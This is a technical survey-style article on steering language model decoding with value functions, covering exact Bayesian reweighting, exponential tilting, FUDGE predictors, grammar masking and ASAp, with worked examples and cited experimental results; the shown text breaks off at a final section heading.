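# Value functions for constraint satisfaction in controlled text generation

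## Constraints, value functions and the next token

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to produce text with a chosen property, for example database code that runs, a reply without insults, or a sentence that ends on a given word. Developers can retrain the model to do this, but retraining is expensive, and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) adds that they must repeat it whenever the goal or the underlying model changes. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and adjust the probability of each word as it generates text.

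This kind of steering requires a way to evaluate unfinished text. The natural measure is a value function, which gives the average score the finished text would get if the model completed it without steering. With exact values, the steering problem is solved, and the proof takes only a few lines. Exact values are almost never available, so practical methods differ in how they approximate them and how they use the approximations.

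### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens. A sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. Generation stops when the sampler draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The number of steps is called the horizon.

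Call the prompt plus the part of the response written so far the prefix, and call the language model itself, which stays frozen throughout, the base model. Write $\pi(z \mid s)$ for the probability that the base model gives to token $z$ after prefix $s$. The probability of a whole response $y = y_1 y_2 \dots y_T$ to a prompt $s_0$ is the product of the probabilities along the way,

$$\pi(y \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_{t-1}),$$

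where $s_t$ is the prefix after $t$ tokens.

A constraint is a condition on the finished text. It is a special case of a reward, which is a number assigned to a finished text. Texts that meet the constraint get 1 and all others get 0. Other rewards, such as a score for helpfulness, can take any value. In both cases, the reward is assigned only after the model has chosen every token.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives a good example of this problem. No word may be longer than five characters, and the text so far reads "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every word is within the limit, but "mortg", the start of "mortgage", already has five characters. The next token has to end the word, and hardly any sensible sentence continues from there. The mistake was starting that word, but the text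 still satisfied the constraint at that point.

Constraints that look trivial have the same problem. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) explains that if a sentence must end in the word "dog", finding the exact probabilities under that condition would require enumerating all the sentences that end that way. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call such targets "non-causal" because the right probability for the first token depends on a sum over everything that could follow it.

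Rejection sampling enforces a constraint without predicting whether a partial text will satisfy it. The base model writes a complete text and, if the text violates the constraint, discards it and starts again. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the simplest unbiased method. The accepted texts follow the base model's distribution conditioned on the constraint: violating texts have probability zero, and valid texts keep their relative probabilities. This is the target distribution that steering is meant to sample from. If the base model meets the constraint with probability $p$, one success takes $1/p$ drafts on average, so a one-in-a-million constraint needs an average of a million drafts per accepted text.

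It takes much less computation to block bad tokens during generation. A program can forbid any token after which no valid text is possible, and commercial systems do this routinely to get well-formed data. The finished texts are valid, but their proportions differ from those of the valid texts the model would write unaided, because blocking accounts for whether success is possible but not how likely it is. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves this with a toy model whose only permitted outputs are "a" and "ba". The model opens with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. Both openings can lead to a valid text, so blocking leaves those odds unchanged. Without blocking, the model stops correctly after "a" 10% of the time and turns "b" into "ba" 1% of the time. About 6% of the valid texts it would write unaided therefore begin with "b", compared with 40% under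 blocking.

### The value function and its average

The value function supplies the missing likelihood. For a prefix $s$ it is the expected final reward when the base model writes the rest:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y) \mid s\,].$$

When the reward is 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that the finished text will meet the constraint. Einbinder and colleagues define it this way for safety, with a reward of 1 for a safe reply. At the end of a text there is nothing left to average over, so $V$ equals the reward.

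A prefix's value can be estimated from rollouts, which are completions of the prefix sampled from the base model. If 40 of 1,000 rollouts meet the constraint, the value is about 0.04. The value depends on which model completes the prefix. Here it is the probability that the base model would meet the constraint without steering, even though a steered model will write the rest of the text.

Values at neighbouring prefixes obey a simple law. Write $sz$ for the prefix $s$ with token $z$ added. Then

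$$V(s) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\, V(sz).$$

The current value is the average of the next values, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. This follows from grouping all completions of $s$ by their first token. The group that starts with $z$ has total probability $\pi(z \mid s)$ and average reward $V(sz)$, so weighting each group's average by its probability and summing gives the overall average, $V(s)$. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a zero "advantage", meaning that the value doesn't change on average when the next token is sampled from the base model. Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale.

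So unless every next token leads to the same chance of success, some tokens raise that chance and others lower it. Steering has to move probability from the tokens that lower it to those that raise it, and the remaining question is how much to move.

### The exact steering rule

Bayes' rule fixes the amount. Let $C$ be the event that the finished text meets the constraint. The probability wanted for the next token is its probability given both the prefix and $C$:

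$$P(z \mid s, C) = \frac{P(z \mid s)\,P(C \mid sz)}{P(C \mid s)} = \pi(z \mid s)\,\frac{V(sz)}{V(s)}.$$

Each token's new probability is its base probability times the value of the prefix it leads to, divided by $V(s)$. The averaging property guarantees that these probabilities sum to one. A program can skip computing $V(s)$ and rescale the products to sum to one, since only their proportions matter.

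The rule predates language models. In probability theory it is called the Doob h-transform, which turns a random process into the same process conditioned on a future event. Alpay and Senturk state it in that form for text that must follow a grammar. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove it for any nonnegative score on finished texts, with constraints as the special case where every score is 0 or 1.

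Does a text written this way, one reweighted token after another, come out with the right probability as a whole? Multiply the steps together:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_{t-1})\,\frac{V(s_t)}{V(s_{t-1})} \;=\; \pi(y \mid s_0)\,\frac{V(s_T)}{V(s_0)} \;=\; \frac{\pi(y \mid s_0)\; r(y)}{V(s_0)}.$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the product telescopes. This leaves the final value, which is the reward, divided by the value at the prompt, which is the base model's overall chance of satisfying the constraint. A text that violates the constraint has reward 0 and therefore probability 0. A valid text has its base-model probability divided by $V(s_0)$, which is the same for every valid text. The result is the base distribution conditioned on the constraint, which rejection sampling also produces.

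The proof assumes only that $V(s_0) > 0$, which is necessary because reweighting cannot produce a text that the base model never writes. The reweighting also rules out dead ends, since it gives probability 0 to any token that leads to a prefix with value 0. The steered model would therefore not have started on "mortgage" unless the text could still be completed validly.

Sampling with a value function can take exponentially less computation than rejection sampling. If a base model writes "a" or "b" with equal probability at each of 30 steps, and the constraint allows only "a", rejection sampling needs about a billion drafts. A sampler with exact values can accept or reject single tokens, which takes two draws per step on average. Rohatgi and colleagues state more generally that the number of drafts needed when rejecting whole texts can double with each added token, even where rejecting single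 tokens never takes more than two draws per token on average.

### A worked example

Suppose the base model starts its text with A (probability 0.9) or B (probability 0.1). The value of each start is the probability that the finished text meets the constraint, which is 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B.

| First token | Base probability | Value after it | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
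| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.153 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.847 |

The products add up to 0.059, which is the value before the first token. On its own, the base model produces a valid text about once in 17 tries. Blocking would change nothing at this step, since both openings can still lead to a valid text. With blocking, nine texts in ten would still start with A, whereas the exact rule nearly reverses those odds.

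A keeps about 15% of the probability, even though B is fifty times more likely to lead to a valid text, because the base model starts with A so often that 15% of its valid texts begin that way, and the target preserves that share. The values of A and B cancel over the full text. The first step multiplies A's probability by 0.01/0.059, or about 0.17, and the later steps multiply the probability of each valid ending after A by 100 in total. For B, the two factors are about 8.5 and 2. The product is about 16.9 in both cases, so every valid text becomes about 17 times as likely as it was under the base model.

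### Rewards that come in degrees

A helpfulness score is not an event, so there is nothing to condition on. The usual target for such rewards comes from an objective that trades reward against closeness to the base model. For any distribution $\mu$ over finished responses, with the prompt left out of the notation, let

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

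The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\mu(y)/\pi(y)\big)$ over texts drawn from $\mu$. It is zero when $\mu$ equals the base distribution and grows as $\mu$ puts more probability on texts that the base model rarely generates. The temperature $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fine-tuning chatbots on people's preferences, uses the same KL-regularised objective. Steering can aim for the same optimum without changing the model's weights.

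The objective has a single best distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Each text's base probability gets a boost that is exponential in its reward, hence the name exponential tilting. For the proof, solve the definition of $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$, and put this into $J$. The terms in $\log \pi$ cancel and leave

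$$J(\mu) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result similarly and traces its history. Physicists know the tilted form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s, and researchers working on fine-tuning language models then largely rediscovered it.

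The last formula also implies that an imperfect sampler with distribution $\mu$ falls short of the best possible score by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\mu$ from $\pi^*$, as Rohatgi and colleagues and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both show. Sampling from nearly the right distribution is therefore the same problem as scoring nearly the best on the objective.

This objective can also encode a constraint, but it enforces the constraint less strictly than conditioning does. If valid texts get a reward of 1 and violating texts get 0, tilting multiplies the odds of a valid text by $e^{1/\beta}$ but leaves violating texts possible. In the A/B example, $\beta = 1$ raises the chance of a valid text from 5.9% to only 14.6%. At $\beta = 0.2$ the chance is about 90%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.9%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the conditional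 one.

The exact next-token rule carries over with one change. The telescoping proof used nothing about the reward except that it was nonnegative, so $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ can take its place throughout, and the value function becomes the expected exponentiated reward. (Its logarithm times $\beta$ is the soft value, which the method Q♯ sets out to learn.)

### Sampling is a different aim from searching

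One reason to sample text, rather than search for the text with the highest reward, is to keep the output varied. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain that without the KL term, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising reward had made the output less fluent and more repetitive.

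Some tasks need only one text. A user who wants a summary reads a single summary, and any correct proof of a theorem will do. Korbak and colleagues accept this for summaries and translations, but reply that the single most probable output is often poor and that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. Searching for the best text and sampling from a distribution are more similar when the constraint is purely yes-or-no, because all valid texts tie for the top reward. Search then returns some valid text, while sampling returns valid texts with the same relative probabilities as under the base model.

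In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used a value function to guide search during text generation. They started with language models already fine-tuned by reinforcement learning and kept the value network from that training, which developers usually discard. Before choosing each token, their program built a tree of possible continuations, used the network to score the unfinished texts, and favoured the tokens that the search had visited most. When the task was to continue a negative prompt in a positive tone, the success rate rose by 34 percentage points over plain sampling from the same fine-tuned model, with similar fluency and diversity. Search therefore need not make the text less fluent, at least when a fluent model proposes the candidates.

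Search and sampling need different value functions. Search needs the best reward still reachable from a prefix, whereas $V$ is the average reward under the base model, and the two can rank prefixes in opposite orders. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with random strings of 0s and 1s, here of length 20. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always earns about 0.002. The exact value of opening with 1 is then twice that of opening with 0, because the reward of 1 is so rare. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-valued prefixes at each step, drops every string that starts with 0 and ends up with 0.002, even if it keeps 512 prefixes at a time. A sampler that follows the exact rule opens with 0 a third of the time, and from there it always earns the full reward. Its average reward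 is above 0.33, far more than beam search earns, even though the sampler isn't designed to maximise reward. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that other cases favour search.

### Three questions for every method

A method could estimate the value of each candidate prefix from rollouts, but it would need many of them when success is rare. Estimating a value of 0.5 with a typical error of a tenth of that value takes about 100 rollouts, while a value of 0.01 takes about 9,900. A steering method also needs values for many candidate tokens at every step. Many methods therefore train a network on rollouts made in advance to predict the final reward from the prefix alone. Others use a reward model built for finished texts, or replace the base model with a simpler language model for which a program can exactly compute the probability of meeting the constraint.

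Even when the values are exact, the distribution a method targets also depends on how those values enter the next-token probabilities. Many methods multiply the base probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ instead of $V$, where $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. With the exact values of the A/B example and $\lambda = 5$, this gives A a probability of 0.44, against 0.153 under the exact rule. Because both calculations use exact values, the gap comes from a difference in target distribution. Mudgal and colleagues, who use the exponential form, remark that the token-by-token objective it solves is more restrictive than the whole-sequence one.

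Rohatgi and colleagues list three sources of error in a trained value network: too few rollouts, imperfect optimisation, and a network that cannot represent the true function. An error's effect depends on its size relative to the value. The exact rule uses only the proportions between competing tokens, so an estimator that halves every value leaves the token probabilities unchanged. But if the estimate for A is 0.02 when the true value is 0.01, A's probability rises from 0.153 to 0.265. Overestimating B's value by the same amount, as 0.51 instead of 0.5, lowers A's probability only to 0.150. A small absolute error therefore distorts the probabilities most when the value is low, and low values also take the most rollouts to measure. In a long text, errors can also compound from step to step, a problem that the backtracking algorithm VGB addresses.

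## FUDGE and the prediction of an attribute from an unfinished text

Researchers were training networks to predict how an unfinished text would turn out well before today's chatbots. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, wanted to control properties that only a complete text has, such as its total length or its quality as a translation. They trained a function $Q$ on complete texts, using the score of the whole text as the target for every prefix. Their program then ranked each candidate token by

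$$\log \pi(z \mid s) + \gamma\, Q(sz),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on the prediction.

To control length, they trained the function to predict how many words were left. In one test, the program had to answer "come on pollyanna let 's go" in exactly 20 tokens. Ordinary beam search started a short reply and padded it with "go go go". With the length predictor, the program wrote a full sentence about driving home and fetching ice cream. The gains in translation were small. BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.9 to 28.3 for their stronger model and from 18.9 to 19.7 for their weaker one. The method adds $\gamma Q$ to a log-probability, which multiplies the probability by $e^{\gamma Q}$, so it is the exponential form of steering. The program used it to search for a single high-scoring text.

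### A predictor inside Bayes' rule

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, made the prediction a probability. The name is short for Future Discriminators for Generation. The method is the exact steering rule that follows from Bayes' rule, with a trained predictor of whether the finished text will have an attribute $a$ in place of the value function:

$$P(z \mid s, a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid sz)\;\pi(z \mid s).$$

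The factor $P(a \mid sz)$ is the value $V(sz)$, which the predictor estimates.

To train the predictor, Yang and Klein start from complete texts with a yes-or-no label and turn every prefix into a separate example with the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of 30 tokens becomes 30 examples, all labelled formal, including the single word "The". These labels are right on average, even though many look absurd individually. If 1,000 training texts begin with the same three words and 300 of them turn out formal, the prediction with the lowest average loss for those three words is 0.3. Longer prefixes hardly ever occur twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

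*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's sentences, points out that ready-made classifiers aren't suited to predicting an attribute from an unfinished text, because developers train them to label complete texts. PPLM, an earlier method from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), also starts from Bayes' rule, but Yang and Klein describe it as greedily optimising the attribute for the text up to and including the next token.

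One of FUDGE's couplets shows the benefit of predicting further ahead. The second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model could already have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, and the line ended "That's pretty clear."

The predictor has to score every candidate token at every step, and GPT-2, the language model in two of the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Yang and Klein therefore used small networks, scored only the 200 most probable tokens under the base model, and gave all other tokens probability zero.

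To impose several attributes at once, FUDGE multiplies their predicted probabilities, or equivalently adds their logarithms. The product is the probability that all the attributes will hold if they are independent given the prefix.

FUDGE needs only the output probabilities from the base model. Developers can therefore swap in a larger base model with the same vocabulary and keep the predictor, which Yang and Klein count as an advantage. But the true values depend on the base model, so after a swap the old predictor estimates the wrong quantity, though it may still be useful.

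### Couplets, topics and translations

In the first experiment, Yang and Klein gave GPT2-Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked whether it did.

FUDGE trains separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million texts written by GPT2-Medium itself. Those texts contain practically no correct couplets, so a single predictor for all three conditions would have almost no positive examples to learn from. Lines that meet one of the conditions are much more common.

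The second experiment tested whether texts stayed on a topic, such as space or politics, when the program was given only a list of typical words for it. For each of seven topics, GPT2-Medium continued 20 neutral openings three times, producing 420 texts of 80 tokens each. Yang and Klein counted how many different words each text used from a second, hidden list, which contained the nearest neighbours of the listed words in a standard table of word vectors. They did not count the listed words themselves because that would have rewarded mere repetition.

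| Method | Couplets that pass | Perplexity | Hidden topic words per text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unsteered | 0% | 44.3 | 0.22 | 37.1 |
| GPT2-Medium, fine-tuned | 21% | 55.8 | 0.28 | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 0% | 60.8 | 0.48 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 70.9 | 0.59 | 40.7 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, so lower values mean more ordinary text. FUDGE's couplets have the highest perplexity here, but some of that is unavoidable. The unsteered model produced no valid lines in 154 attempts, so even exact conditioning would have to pick texts that the model rarely writes.

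Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, largely because the checker rejects loose rhymes and shortened syllables, and a fifth of his lines contain words missing from its pronouncing dictionary. Yang and Klein acknowledge that a program could pass every time by enforcing metre and rhyme word by word. They avoided this because it doesn't work for attributes like topic or formality, which no rule can check on a partial text.

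Human ratings in the topic experiment matched the word counts. Judges rated 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, against 45% of PPLM's in the same comparison, and found FUDGE's slightly more fluent. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate all 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours. A cruder baseline that added a fixed bonus to every listed word often collapsed into repetition, in one case writing "imports" over and over.

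Topic control departs from Bayes' rule, however. A text can be about space without containing all the words on the list, so multiplying the probabilities of all $N$ words would demand too much. Yang and Klein instead added

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(w_j \mid sz)$$

to each candidate's log-probability, with $\lambda = 4$. They motivate this as requiring a random selection of four words from the list. But the formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and the exact rule would need the logarithm of the average. Each predictor also covers only the text from the current token onwards, which keeps the model on topic after it has used a word once. As a result, the final scores don't correspond to one fixed reward for the finished text, and the telescoping proof doesn't apply even if every word prediction is exact. In practice $\lambda$ works as a guidance strength. Doubling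 it to 8 raised the count of hidden words from 0.59 to 0.76 and perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

The third experiment used a Spanish-to-English translation model on transcripts of informal phone calls, aiming for more formal English with the same meaning. The formality predictor was trained on part of an existing collection of English sentences labelled formal or informal, and a separate classifier, trained on another part, scored the results. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 17.0 to 18.0. With a translation model first fine-tuned on such calls, formality rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and BLEU hardly changed. A baseline that translated first and then rewrote the result in a formal style scored 0.96 on formality, but its BLEU fell to 7.9 because it lost much of the meaning.

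The experiments show real gains in control, but they don't test whether FUDGE samples from the right distribution, because every method drew each token from a shortlist of ten for couplets and topics, and always took the top token for translation.

### Attributes that depend on each other

Multiplying the predictions for separate attributes can give a badly wrong result even when each prediction is exact. Suppose a text must be both formal and short, and the base model is equally likely to start it with opening A or opening B. After A, half the texts are formal and the other half are short, but none are both. After B, 40% are both and the rest are neither. The products are $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for A and $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ for B, so the steered model picks A 61% of the time. The exact rule would always pick B, because no text that starts with A is both formal and short.

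Yang and Klein assumed independence in all three experiments. They call metre, rhyme and sentence ending "roughly independent" and concede that the assumption may be imperfect for topic words. For translation, they assumed that formality is independent of the Spanish sentence's meaning, so their predictor received only the English text. Training one predictor on the combined label would avoid assuming that the attributes are independent, but positive examples may then be as scarce as correct couplets were.

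*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) still combines attributes by multiplying their probabilities, even for texts that should be both political and non-toxic, which it describes as possibly anti-correlated attributes.

### Good tokens outside the top 200

FUDGE considers only the base model's top 200 candidates, so if the only rhyming word ranks 201st, FUDGE can't choose it, regardless of the predictor's score. Yang and Klein tested the effect of this limit by varying the number of candidates in the topic experiment. With 100, 200 and 400 candidates, the texts contained an average of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61 hidden topic words, so going beyond 200 gained little.

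Topic control is an easy case, since many different words can keep a text on topic. A rhyme at a fixed position leaves far fewer options. Yang and Klein report that most failed couplets missed the rhyme, didn't end the sentence on the tenth syllable, or followed a first line whose last word was not in the dictionary. They didn't vary the cut for couplets, so it isn't clear how many of these failures the cut caused.

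The cut also makes steered text look more fluent than it should, because removing improbable tokens lowers perplexity with or without a predictor. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) ran FUDGE on a newer model, OPT-6.7B, with 100 candidates per token. Perplexity was 22.1, compared with 49.9 for the unsteered model. They attribute the difference to the cut, because all the other methods they compared sampled from the full vocabulary.

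*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Glandorf and colleagues that uses FUDGE to steer a Llama model towards particular grammatical constructions in conversation. Like the original FUDGE, the system discards improbable tokens before scoring the rest.

### Whose texts the predictor learns from

The value function averages over the base model's possible continuations, but a predictor trained on sentences written by people estimates how those people would have continued. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) make this objection to FUDGE in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, saying that the two factors in its Bayes formula come from different distributions. The objection applies to FUDGE's formality predictor but not to its couplet and topic predictors, which were trained on text generated by GPT2-Medium itself.

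Meng and colleagues sampled their training texts from the base model and labeled them with a separate classifier. On formal translation, their system scored 3 BLEU points higher than FUDGE and produced formal sentences more often. The source of the texts may not explain the whole gain, because Meng and colleagues also penalized predictions that break the averaging law, under which a prefix's value equals the average of the values of its possible next steps.

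They give a theoretical reason for the penalty. If every prediction is within a factor $\delta$ of the true value, the KL divergence between the exact target and the steered distribution is below $(2L+2)\ln\delta$ for a text of $L$ tokens. If the predictions also satisfy the averaging law, the bound drops to $2\ln\delta$, regardless of length. For predictions within 10% of the true value and a text of 100 tokens, the two bounds are about 19 and 0.19.

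The proportion of positive labels in the training data affects the probabilities that the network predicts. Yang and Klein didn't balance the labels for their metre predictor, and they suspected that balancing would have improved it. Balancing might make a rare attribute easier to learn, but it also inflates the predictions. If one text in ten has the attribute, reweighting to equal shares multiplies the odds of success at every prefix by nine. Two candidate tokens with true values of 0.1 and 0.5 would then get 0.5 and 0.9, so the rule would boost the better token 1.8 times as much as the worse one, when it should boost it five times as much. A developer can undo this by dividing the predicted odds by nine, but only if they know the original proportion. They can't use a labelled collection from elsewhere to find out how often the base model itself would produce the attribute.

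Predictors trained on outside text can still steer generation, though Pei and colleagues had mixed results when they trained FUDGE predictors on existing labelled datasets. The success rate for continuing positive film reviews in a negative tone rose from 17% to 53%. Average toxicity fell from 0.152 to 0.128 on random prompts, but only from 0.375 to 0.355 on the most toxic ones. A measure of gender bias did not change, probably because 792 training sentences were too few for such a subtle attribute.

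### What the regression converges to

With the base model's own texts, training on final labels does aim at the true value function. Mudgal and colleagues proved this for a version of FUDGE that they call CD-FUDGE, which works with any reward and uses squared error. Let $V_\theta$ be the network's prediction with parameters $\theta$. Training minimises the gap between the prediction at each prefix and the reward that this particular text went on to earn:

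$$L_F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t \tfrac12 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - r(y)\big)^2.$$

The ideal loss would use the true value instead:

$$L^*(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t \tfrac12 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V(s_t)\big)^2.$$

Expanding the squares shows that the two losses differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. Both contain $V_\theta(s_t)^2$, and the terms $r(y)^2$ and $V(s_t)^2$ don't depend on $\theta$. The remaining terms contain $V_\theta(s_t)\,r(y)$ in one loss and $V_\theta(s_t)\,V(s_t)$ in the other. These have the same average, because $V_\theta(s_t)$ is fixed for a given prefix and the average of $r(y)$ over the base model's completions is $V(s_t)$ by definition. Meng and colleagues do a similar calculation for cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classifiers.

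From this, Mudgal and colleagues conclude that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges to the parameters that minimise the ideal loss. The theorem requires limits on how steep the loss can be and a condition called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which rules out points where training could stall before reaching the minimum. Neural networks don't necessarily satisfy that condition. Even the minimum is only the best approximation the network can represent, and it gives most weight to prefixes that the base model writes often, whereas a steered model may often write rarer ones.

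The theorem also does not make the true values easy to learn. Each training text supplies only one outcome for all its prefixes, and if the attribute is rare, nearly every label is zero. Meng and colleagues suggest using a partly trained predictor to generate more texts that have the attribute, then reweighting them so that the average still matches the base model.

Weng and colleagues argue that a network can't easily learn to make this prediction reliably, because it has to account implicitly for all the likely continuations of a prefix and their properties. Their system, TRACE, approximates the base model with a hidden Markov model, which is simple enough that a program can sum over all continuations exactly. It combines this with a basic classifier that multiplies one weight per token. Although the classifier ignores word order, TRACE outperformed FUDGE at reducing toxicity. It took only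 about 10% longer than unsteered generation. Its values are exact for the hidden Markov model, so their accuracy for the base model depends on how closely the two models match in the probabilities they assign to continuations.

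## Keywords, grammars and the probability of a valid ending

When a program can check a constraint, part of the value function can be computed instead of learned. After each token, a parser can check whether the text so far is the beginning of any valid query or data file. If it isn't, its value is exactly zero.

### Masking as a value estimate of 0 or 1

Outlines and XGrammar, two common tools for producing well-formed output, use only this free part to block invalid tokens. Blocking, also known as masking, amounts to the exact steering rule with a crude value estimate:

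$$\hat V(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some valid text begins with } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes masking this way. The zeros are correct, so every text that a masked model finishes is valid, but the ones are usually too high. In the A/B example, both openings get a 1, which leaves A's probability at 0.9, while the exact rule gives 0.153.

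Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking agrees with the exact rule at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. Otherwise the KL divergence between the exact probabilities and the masked ones is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P(\cdot \mid s, C)}\left[\log \frac{V(sz)}{\bar V}\right],$$

where $\bar V$ is the average value of the allowed tokens under masking. For the A/B example this is 1.54, and the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is 0.75.

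Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B to write a binary string ending in 1, which it did about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and once it has written a 0, the mask forces it to finish 00000, which breaks the instruction.

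The distortion can be almost total. When Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write strings of 16 balanced brackets, nested at most three deep, the total variation distance between the masked distribution and the target was 0.996. That case is extreme because, without a mask, the model would write such a string only about once in ten million attempts. For small sets of permitted JSON strings, which are closer to everyday use, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Nie and colleagues also prove that speculative decoding, a popular speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to verify, does not change the distortion. The verification step reproduces the distribution it is given, which in these systems is the masked one.

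### Learning from the probability that a mask removes

Park and colleagues call the missing quantity "expected future grammaticality". It is the value function for the constraint that the text follows a grammar. Their algorithm, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), starts as ordinary masking and improves its value estimates with every text it generates. The mask keeps all these texts valid, but the algorithm records how much probability the base model had put on the forbidden tokens and uses this to update its estimates.

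After generating each text, ASAp works backwards from the last token. It sets the value of every forbidden continuation to 0, leaves every permitted continuation it has never visited at 1, and uses the averaging law to recompute the value of each prefix on the path.

A simplified version of the binary example, from Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, shows the effect. If the base model picks five digits by fair coin flips, 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid, so each should have probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Suppose ASAp writes 00000 first. Working backwards, it finds that 0000 has a value of 1/2, 000 a value of 1/4, 00 a value of 1/8 and the opening 0 a value of 1/16. The opening 1 keeps its value of 1, which happens to be correct. On the next draw, ASAp therefore starts with 0 with probability

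$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16}}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac{1}{17}.$$

One sample was enough here because only one valid string starts with 0. In general, the estimates start too high and never fall below the true values. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to those values as the number of samples grows, if the base model always stops eventually. Their proof does not establish how many samples this takes.

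They tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. Fifteen problems asked for small programs that manipulate strings, 15 for formulas over four-bit numbers, and six for parse trees of English sentences. They compared expectations under masking and ASAp with those under the target distribution. For the string programs, the total squared gap was 2.26 with masking and 1.24 with ASAp. For the formulas, it was 1.85 with masking and 0.80 with ASAp. ASAp did slightly worse on the parse trees, with a gap of 0.16 against 0.11 for masking.

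Results varied widely between problems. On one string problem, ASAp converged quickly and produced a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for masking. On another, which asked for a program that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", ASAp converged slowly and produced a correct program 69 times, compared with 363 for masking, whose bias happened to favour the most likely answer. On some problems the KL divergence had barely improved after 2,000 samples, and Park and colleagues name slow convergence as the main limitation.

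This happens because ASAp must discover errors one path at a time. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares ASAp to sampling without replacement and notes that when invalid texts are common, the number of errors to find grows exponentially with length. ASAp can then be about as slow as rejection sampling. ASAp also leaves the value of every unvisited prefix at 1, however many similar prefixes it has visited.

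### A predictor that reads the parser's state

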